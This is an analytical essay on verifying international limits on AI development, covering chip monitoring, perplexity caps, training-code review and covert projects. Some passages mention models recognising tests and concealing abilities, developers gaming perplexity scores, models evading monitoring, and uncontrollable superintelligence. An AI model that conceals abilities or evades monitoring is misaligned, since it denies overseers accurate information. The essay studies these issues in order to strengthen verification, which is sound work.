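Governments could try to eliminate the models instead of finding the chips, but nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett points out that even tamper-proof logs of the whole process would not prove this, because someone might have extracted the model through physical signals from the hardware. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

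Barnett therefore thinks that creating a catastrophically dangerous model should at least trigger both monitoring of the developer's inference and surveillance to stop copies of it from leaving. Even these measures might fail if a copy had left before the surveillance began. This is the main reason Barnett wants governments to prevent the training of such models.

#### Why automated research may still need many chips

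A few chips can run an AI researcher, but a large and fast research effort needs far more. Scher notes that a project trying to advance the frontier would also have to confirm its ideas in larger experiments, which are easier to detect. It could not safely run them on a monitored cluster either, because under Scher's proposal inspectors would review the code of training runs there and look for undeclared methods.

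These are good reasons to expect that monitoring large data centres would make rapid automated research much harder to hide. They apply less well to a project that can work slowly and only aims to train a dangerous model with the chips it has. The 24 least compute-intensive innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue took about five weeks of computation on 16 H100s. If half of those chips ran AI workers instead, the same experiments would take about ten weeks.

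Failed experiments and the final training run would add to that time, but inspectors would still have to find such a project's chips to stop it.

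## Measuring algorithmic progress directly

Inspectors who cannot find every chip or watch every researcher could look for the results of secret research instead. A better training method has little effect until someone trains a model with it, and that model will be more capable than expected for its training compute. If inspectors can access the models, measuring their capabilities could therefore reveal software progress that counting FLOP would miss.

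### Capability tests

MIRI's draft treaty allows some training below 10^24 FLOP, so developers would keep producing new models. If they used only the methods known when the agreement began, their best scores on a fixed set of tests should soon stop rising. A later jump would suggest that someone had exceeded the compute limit or found a better method. Scher lists testing for such unexplained gains as one way to monitor declared AI companies.

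To call a gain unexplained, inspectors need to know what score to expect from a given amount of training compute. They could adapt the method that Epoch AI uses to separate software gains from compute gains in past models. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, capability rises by 0.168 each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If a new model scored 0.1 above the level expected for its compute, its training methods would be about 1.8 times as efficient as the old ones (e^(0.1/0.168)). The leading models have recently improved by about 0.6 a year, so a gain of 0.1 is about two months of progress.

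The conversion is imprecise because a gain of 0.1 could correspond to anything from a 1.6-fold to a 2.7-fold improvement, depending on which Llama models are used to estimate compute. Scores can also rise when a developer tunes a model to the test, lets it reason for longer or gives it better tools. Inspectors could reduce these effects by keeping the questions secret and holding reasoning time and tools constant, but they would still have to investigate the cause of any rise.

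A flat score is even weaker evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the main limitations of testing finished models. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. A developer could also train a model to conceal an ability. Auditors could try to bring out hidden abilities with a short round of extra training, but failing to find an ability does not prove its absence, because a better prompt or training method might still reveal it.

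Inspectors would also be unable to test a hidden project's model. They could detect its methods only if those methods also appeared in a declared model.

### Perplexity as a limit

Capability tests usually measure a model after post-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes measuring the pre-trained model by its perplexity, which describes how well it predicts text that its developer kept out of the training data. Pachocki argues that the pre-trained model's quality is the thing to track because most techniques for building AI systems harness an intelligence that comes from pre-training.

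A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7.4 equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), this loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities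 at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.

A better training method achieves a lower loss with the same compute. Suppose an old method reaches a loss of 0.85 with 10^24 FLOP and a new one reaches 0.80 with the same amount. Inspectors who counted operations would see no difference between the two runs, but a rule against losses below 0.82 would allow the first model and forbid the second. Officials would not have to tighten this rule as pre-training became more efficient, whereas they would have to keep lowering a compute threshold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI but prefers it to compute alone for this reason.

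Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Governments would have to settle these questions before they could write a perplexity limit into a treaty.

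Such a limit might start to matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. But 13 models are few for estimating a change in slope. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts this explanation.

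### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The main limitation of loss as a measure of algorithmic progress is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for output that scores well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal capability index.

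| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points more than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 has a lower loss. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had almost the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to build models with a loss more than slightly below GPT-4's, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed most of the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

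In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap would slow progress. Ivanov modelled the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 openly published reasoning models, released from January 2025 to July 2026, as a function of release date and the perplexity of the underlying pre-trained model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress without better pre-training was 52 per cent as fast (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If this carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially if companies responded to a cap by putting all their effort into stages other than pre-training.

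Kaplan expects that response and warns that more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough that post-training alone might turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then build more capable systems despite the cap.

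#### Comparing and gaming the scores

Kaplan's other objection is that a developer could change the score without changing what the model can do, for instance by altering the training mix or the format of the test. Under a cap, a developer would want its model to look worse than it is, the reverse of the usual incentive on benchmarks. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones exist. They also think it may be unclear what counts as gaming if a company has an ordinary reason to change its training objective.

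Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, the average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and only the second company has crossed a limit of 0.9. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to any limit. Inspectors could fix the token problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble one test set for everyone.

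A more basic difficulty is that perplexity depends on how well a model judges its confidence, as well as on whether its first choice is correct. A model that gives the right token a probability of 99 per cent nine times in ten and 0.01 per cent the tenth time has an average loss of 0.93. A second model that always gives the right token 45 per cent and a wrong one 55 per cent has a lower loss, 0.80, although its first choice is always wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a Transformer of the usual kind predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong with very low perplexity. This result concerns particular sequences, but over a large and varied body of text, lower loss has been associated with greater capability. The proof is therefore more a reason to use good test data than to abandon perplexity.

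No one knows at what loss a model becomes dangerous, either. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. Officials would have to guess at a safe limit on loss, just as they do with FLOP.

#### What a perplexity cap leaves open

A cap on loss does not stop researchers from finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that companies would use the waiting time to develop better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that this would create a software overhang, a stock of unused methods. This is the most serious gap for a treaty, because a hidden project that obtained those methods could ignore the cap.

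Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity cap is worthwhile, because it would slow development and companies could amend the rule as they found its faults. They would prefer to pair it with limits on pre-training research. That seems right for companies that accept inspection. A perplexity limit could reduce the constant revision that a FLOP threshold needs, but inspectors would need access to every model they measure. A FLOP threshold would also remain useful for deciding which training runs to examine.

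### Reviewing training code for unknown methods

Inspectors could also look for new methods in the code of training runs. Scher lists this check on declared chips separately from a proposed code review for AI companies, which has a different purpose and covers everything an organisation writes. A secret team might discover a better method on eight unregistered GPUs without any inspector seeing the experiments. But to use the method in a large run on a monitored cluster, the team would have to put it into code that inspectors read before they approve the run.

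With the review in place, a team could therefore use a hidden discovery only on hidden chips. How much that matters depends on the largest training run the agreement allows. Under MIRI's draft, 16 unregistered H100s could do a fifth of the computation of the largest legal run in one year, so a team that kept its new method off monitored clusters would lose a factor of five in compute. It might lose a further factor of 1.8 if the method's benefit grew with scale as strongly as the average gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. If an agreement allowed runs of 10^26 FLOP, the loss of compute alone would be 500-fold. Code review would thus add much more protection to an agreement with a high threshold than to one that already forbids large runs.

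Recognising an unknown method is harder than recognising a banned one. The simplest rule would be to approve a set of known training recipes and require developers to justify any departure from them. Inspectors could then use software, which is good at finding differences, instead of judging whether unfamiliar code is an important advance. Developers would have to do a lot of paperwork, though, even for changes that fixed a bug or adapted the code to a new chip.

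Reading the code would also miss improvements in the data, which saved more compute than better recipes did in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments. Scher lists reviewing the training data for prohibited improvements as another check. This is difficult because there is so much data, and because carefully designed synthetic exercises may look much like any other set of math problems.

Inspectors could use loss to detect undeclared changes to a training run. Developers can predict a large run's loss from smaller ones, so inspectors could train small models with the approved recipe and forecast the full run's loss. If the finished model predicted text much better than the forecast implied, the operator had probably used something it had not declared. A small reduction in the compute needed would fall within the forecast's normal error, but a tenfold reduction should be visible. The check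 assumes that the operator has not deliberately made the loss look worse, so inspectors would still have to examine the code and data for the kinds of gaming that Larsen and colleagues describe.

### Tracking how much research AI does

Officials who revise a compute threshold need to know how fast methods will improve, but tests of existing models measure only past progress. Tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems could give earlier warning. According to oaoage, Kaplan proposes tracking this alongside overall capability and models' ability to evade monitoring.

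Companies hold almost all the relevant data. They know what share of their research compute goes to AI workers, how much of their code those AI workers write and how much time human researchers spend on each task. Some have published such data voluntarily. For example, OpenAI has reported the growth in its compute for internal coding, and Anthropic has published a survey of its staff. An agreement would have to require regular reporting, with the same definitions for every company.

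The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up.

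If the pace of software progress doubled, from a tenfold efficiency gain every year to one every six months, efficiency would grow a hundredfold a year, and limits that officials revised annually would need a safety margin of 100 instead of 10. However, METR measured the pace of capability gains, some of which came from more compute, so its figure cannot be converted directly into a rate of software progress.

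Readers cannot check METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say where it had relied on redacted material, and it shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. A domestic regulator might accept that arrangement, but a rival government would have to trust METR's word about evidence it could not see, and would have good reason to want the evidence itself.

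Outside evaluators' access to AI companies is improving. In September 2026, leading companies committed to letting them see training, evaluation and deployment much as employees do, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Apollo Research warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Evaluators inside a company could check its automation figures against its logs and talk to the people who work with the AI systems. A hidden project would report nothing, but officials could still use declared companies' figures to roughly estimate what such a project could do with similar models.

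### Publishing all AI research

Evidence of a developer's progress would often also help a rival catch up. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would deal with this by ending secrecy about AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR examines the idea in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Under the plan, everyone could see anything that an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's architecture, and could run any experiment that a researcher can run. Model weights would stay inaccessible even to researchers, and customers' data would stay private. If a government disliked something in the published research, the parties would discuss it and perhaps agree to a ban.

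Cotra bases the case for openness partly on METR's own difficulties. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies a questionnaire in which every question obviously related to that risk, and could not just ask them to describe their training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

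With open research, outsiders would not need to know in advance which facts mattered. Cotra expects they would agree sooner on which practices are dangerous and could see directly whether a company was following the rules. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good inspectors, since they have the expertise to spot a violation and a motive to report it. Openness would also make it harder for a company to build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies depend on.

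Several checks on software progress would become easier too. Officials could learn of a more efficient training method when its inventors did and adjust the threshold before anyone used it at scale. Code reviewers would have a complete public record of known methods, so they could more easily notice anything absent from it.

Cotra acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects governments to settle for more limited outside auditing, which would make it harder to know whether the AI systems deserve trust.

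Open publication would also give every new method to any hidden project. Suppose that each year a project's own research doubles its compute efficiency and published research would triple it again. The 2,500-fold gain that brings the earlier example of a dangerous model within reach of 16 H100s would take the project about 11 years on its own, but 4.4 years with the published methods. A later ban would not take those methods back, since the project's researchers could read the work at the same time as the governments deciding whether to forbid it.

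MIRI's draft does the opposite and forbids publishing banned research. This fits an agreement that aims to end such research, because there should then be little to publish. Plan A lets AI development continue slowly, so its researchers would keep producing methods that somebody could misuse. If companies kept those methods secret, the methods would be only as safe as the companies' security, and a major state might steal them anyway. Publication would most help small groups that have chips and skilled people but no intelligence service to steal the methods for them.

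## How long an agreement could hold against a hidden project

No known combination of chip registers, interviews and intelligence work would find every AI chip, so an agreement has to survive some cheating. How long it survives depends on how fast the hidden project advances compared with everyone else. The hidden project advances with its own chips, its own software and any methods that leak to it. The monitored world has far more chips, but the agreement limits what it may do with them.

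### The race in effective compute

The two sides are easiest to compare in effective compute, which multiplies hardware by the efficiency of the software:

relative strength = (hidden chips / monitored chips) × (hidden efficiency / monitored efficiency)

A project with 1 per cent as many chips as the monitored world, and equally good software, has 1 per cent as much effective compute. It matches the monitored world's effective compute if its software becomes 100 times as efficient as the monitored world's.

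The hidden project cannot catch up by copying alone, because a perfect copy only makes its software equal to the monitored world's. It also needs a 100-fold efficiency gain from discoveries that nobody else makes. If every monitored method leaks, the monitored world's software progress cancels out of the formula. The project then catches up only if its own discoveries raise efficiency faster than the monitored world adds chips.

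The table assumes that the hidden project starts with 1 per cent of the chips and equal software, and never gets more chips.

| Monitored chips | Monitored software | Hidden project's software | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Frozen | 10× a year | 2 years |
| Fixed | Frozen | 3× a year | 4.2 years |
| Fixed | Frozen | 1.57× a year | 10 years |
| Doubling every year | Frozen | 3× a year | 11 years |
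| Doubling every year | 3× a year, all of it leaked | The leaked 3×, times 1.57× of its own | Never |

The rates of 3× and 10× are high for a hidden project, because they come from an industry with thousands of researchers and growing compute. The 1.57× is Patel and Han's figure for progress at a constant, very small scale. If researchers duplicate each other's work as much as Forethought assumes, a project with a hundredth of the industry's people and chips would progress at about a sixteenth of its pace. A 100-fold gain that takes the industry two years would then take the project 32 years. If automated research made the project eight times faster, which is Forethought's median estimate of the speedup from full automation, it would take four.

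However, the hidden project could train a dangerous model while still far behind the monitored world, as in the earlier example of 16 unregistered H100s. A research ban delays this by depriving the project of new methods to copy, but it also stops the monitored world from improving its own software. The strategies below differ mainly on whether governments should worry more about the project's absolute capability or its relative position.

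### How large a hidden project could be

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A proposes a deal between the United States and China. Its supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

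In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or a quarter of 1 per cent of the world's total of about 200 million. Half of that total is used for AI research, so the project would need software 200 times as efficient to match the world's research compute.

A state that hid half a million H100-equivalents would not have to wait for better software. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in under an hour and a half. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP assumed earlier for a dangerous model would take about a month.

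In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including post-training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for agreements that rely on compute verification, and suspects that unmonitored chips could soon be enough to make published methods dangerous. A reply points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. But 500,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in six days and ten times as much in two months, so the exact figure matters little at that scale.

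Existing chip controls are not tight enough to rule out a hidden project. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips continue to reach China despite years of American export controls. Distributed training also makes chip counting harder, because the total number of unmonitored chips then matters more than the size of any one cluster.

The longer the race, the more likely the project is to suffer hardware failures or be discovered. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan believes that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If that is right and the project could not replace them, it would lose most of its hardware before the end of the ten- and eleven-year races in the table. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a project would have a 39 per cent chance of staying hidden for 4.2 years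 and a 9 per cent chance of staying hidden for 11.

The AI Futures Project thinks it very likely that someone would detect a hidden project of 500,000 chips, though it is less sure of this than of its estimates for later years. In its scenario, lie detectors and privacy-preserving monitoring are good enough by 2040 that governments are confident no hidden project exists. That confidence depends on technology that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. The day after the plan's release, Larsen acknowledged that the team had conflicting intuitions about hidden projects and remained substantially uncertain. The AI Futures Project lists hidden projects among the subjects that most need further research.

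### Halting early

MIRI's strategy is to halt AI progress well before it becomes dangerous. Its draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would keep current, safe uses of AI but stop capabilities from advancing, using low training thresholds and research restrictions. A hidden project would then start further from superintelligence, have few new discoveries to copy, and have to make most of the remaining progress itself.

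Barnett gives the fullest argument for acting early. He identifies 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| How reversible | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate and spread without people |
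| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence |

Three of the four reversible developments are political. A government that has refused inspections for years can change its mind in a week, but nobody can make researchers around the world forget a training method. If governments wait for the politics to improve, the technical conditions for an agreement may be gone by then.

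Barnett writes that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Nobody knows how widely chips can spread before tracking them becomes hopeless, or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Nobody can reliably measure whether a system could start dangerous AI development on its own, either. Barnett therefore advises governments to act before the evidence is clear.

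This is a stronger argument for preparing than for halting immediately. If the point of no return can't be seen, nobody can show that it is close, and halting now would give up real benefits. Barnett recommends measures short of a halt. Governments would locate existing stocks of chips, steer small buyers towards cloud services, keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries and require AI companies to report their capabilities. These measures would keep a halt possible while giving up fairly little today.

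A halt today would also be especially expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that it would probably mean shutting down data centres until better verification tools let them reopen.

#### A hidden project during a long halt

The AI Futures Project objects to a long halt partly because it might make a modest hidden project more valuable. The discussion of Plan A includes a scenario in which the world has dismantled its chip industry and is still negotiating in 2040 over how to restart AI development. Meanwhile, a hidden project with perhaps 100,000 GPUs has improved its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude since 2030. It is a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow a few years after that.

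That scenario needs only modest progress, since one or two orders of magnitude in ten years is 1.26× to 1.58× a year. Patel and Han measured almost exactly the upper figure. The author thinks it is not obvious whether such a project would succeed, and says that a halt that looks permanent might be as good as Plan A or better.

The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry is less worried about hidden projects. The commenter argues that governments willing to destroy their own chip factories would probably fear AI too much to build it secretly, and that espionage would be more than 70 per cent likely to expose any hidden project. A secret AI would also have few computers and robots to take over in such a world, and any attempt to build more would be visible.

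Another participant doubts that fear would be enough, because each government can gain power by building an AI slightly more capable than the agreement allows, wherever the limit is set. If both governments believed that AI was more dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and still be tempted to exceed it. The first commenter replies that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would benefit from cheating.

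### Letting monitored compute grow

Plan A, the proposal in AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, tries to keep hidden projects behind by letting everyone else move ahead. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

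The two powers also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each places its newest data centres where the other could destroy them. A country that broke the deal to race ahead would then risk losing the hardware it needed.

The plan treats chips and algorithms differently because a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Monitored companies would therefore improve their AI mainly by adding compute, while regulators held back algorithmic progress. This is close to the fourth row of the table above, in which the hidden project takes 11 years to catch up instead of 4.2. If the world's research compute in the scenario doubled every year, it would grow from 200 times the hidden project's compute to 1,600 times in three years.

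Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, which raise monitored companies' efficiency without raising the hidden project's. A single paper can spread a new architecture or optimisation method, but a small secret team would get much less use from a huge library of training exercises, software designed together with particular hardware, or a method that works only at large scale.

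#### A method that needs little compute

A fundamentally more efficient way to train AI could defeat this strategy. One critic in the discussion expects researchers to find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and says the plan does nothing to stop them. An author calls this overstated because the plan makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. But the authors accept that if research is open, any hidden project would immediately learn of a new paradigm, and nobody could undo this.

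One critic would let only vetted researchers see advanced methods, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter notes that both governments would then have the new algorithm, and each could run it secretly. The agreement would last only if each government feared the result enough to refuse to use the algorithm, even while suspecting that the other might use it. Secrecy would hinder smaller groups more than the two governments most able to run a hidden project.

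Other participants think such a discovery is unlikely, and one estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a similar share, 88 per cent, but their data come from years when compute budgets were growing.

#### Slow regulators

Plan A also relies on governments to recognise and restrain algorithmic progress. The commenter who favours dismantling the chip industry gives a hypothetical example of why this would be difficult. An Indian company publishes a vague account of a dataset that makes its model subtly smarter. An American agency with 200 staff hears about it from academics while handling complaints about bias, persuasion and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency has talked to the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and no leader thinks the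 matter is worth a diplomatic crisis.

The commenter concludes that such regulation could slow progress by at most a factor of two. That limit is a guess, but the weakness described in the story is real, because many small improvements that nobody wants to fight over can add up to a large one. According to another comment, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has since said that most of the slowdown must come from regulation because transparency alone will not discourage enough research.

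A variant of the plan would avoid this problem by restricting chips instead. Algorithmic progress could continue, but scarce compute would slow it. The commenter who proposed the variant thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and the AI Futures Project counts it among about five plans that compete with its own. The variant would be easier to enforce, but the monitored world would give up the growing hardware lead that protects it in Plan A.

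#### If the deal collapses

The longer a deal lets compute grow, the more dangerous it becomes to break. Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because companies could quickly move them to capabilities research if the rules failed. If monitored compute doubled every year for ten years and the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with about 1,000 times as much compute as when it stopped. The threat to destroy data centres is meant to discourage violations, but it works only while both governments believe it.

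A halt leaves less hardware to redirect, though existing chips would remain. The more drastic proposal would destroy many of those chips, along with the factories and their machines, and disperse the engineers. Its author estimates that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the agreement. The AI Futures Project replies that a pause achieves less if nobody uses the time to improve AI safety with the help of capable AI systems.

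A deal could also fail because its members disagree about what to allow next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would make compute visible but gives them no procedures for making decisions. MIRI's draft does have voting rules, but the United States and China each have a veto, so either could block a necessary change.

### Following the frontier and buying time

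In RAND's approach, Baker and colleagues intend their threshold of thousands of high-end chips to move with the most advanced AI development. They avoid defining it by today's leading chips because hardware that now fills an industrial data centre may one day be consumer equipment. Monitoring the same amount of compute would eventually mean inspecting ordinary people's computers.

As the frontier moves up, activities that inspectors once monitored fall below the line. Governments would therefore accept that smaller groups will eventually reach today's frontier capabilities, and use the delay to prepare. If a hidden project has 1 per cent of the leaders' compute and the same software, its lag in years is:

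lag = ln(100) / ln(yearly growth in the leaders' effective compute)

At the recent growth rate of about 10× a year, a small project lags the frontier by two years. If an agreement slowed growth to 2× a year, the lag would be 6.6 years. Slower progress at the frontier gives everyone more warning of what a small project will be able to do, unless the project finds a much better method of its own.

During that time, governments could test the leading models, learn which capabilities were coming and repair the weaknesses those models exposed. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience helps whether an agreement fails because of a hidden project, a new method or a change of government, and it doesn't require a rival's consent. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated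 AI R&D* recommends investing in resilience alongside verification. It also calls for a fully verifiable data centre and for intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without the other side's cooperation.

This approach is weak because it assumes that the first dangerous system will appear under supervision and that people will still be able to respond. Better-secured software may protect a hospital from an AI-assisted attack, but it may do little against a superintelligence that its developers cannot control. MIRI wants to prevent such a system from being built. RAND's methods could verify compliance with a rule against developing one, but governments would have to adopt the rule before frontier AI reached that level.

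Small-scale use is another gap. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when few copies are running. Network taps and security features in chips might let inspectors monitor such use, but its power draw could fall within the power sensors' margin of error, and too few people would be involved for inspectors to rely on whistleblowers.

### How much doubt a state can accept

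Arms control verification has never had to catch every violation. In 1988, the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. The START I treaty of 1991 allowed each superpower 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Sixty hidden warheads would have exceeded that limit by 1 per cent and hardly changed the military balance.

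A hidden 1 per cent of AI chips is harder to tolerate than sixty hidden warheads because research can multiply what the chips can do, while the number of warheads stays the same. A 100-fold software gain would make the chips equivalent to the entire monitored stock, so a violation that is insignificant when it begins can become decisive without any added hardware. Automated research would also leave less time to stop the project after it is detected.

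Inspectors would rarely have proof of a hidden project. As an illustration, suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has one, and its monitoring would raise an alarm in 70 per cent of cases where a project existed and 10 per cent of cases where none did. After an alarm, the chance of a real project would be only 27 per cent, which the government may find too low to justify an attack. Without an alarm, the chance would still be 1.7 per cent, which may be too high for the government to trust its rival completely.

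Agreements can reduce this doubt by requiring the accused country to answer questions and admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency then refers apparent violations to governments, which decide what to do. Barnett thinks enforcing an AI agreement might require military force in extreme cases, and that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably be willing to use it.

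How much doubt a government can accept depends on its lead. Under Plan A, a government whose side had 200 times the hidden project's research compute could wait for better evidence, unless it suspected a breakthrough. Under a halt, the same project might already have enough chips to train a dangerous model, so the government would need to find the project within weeks.
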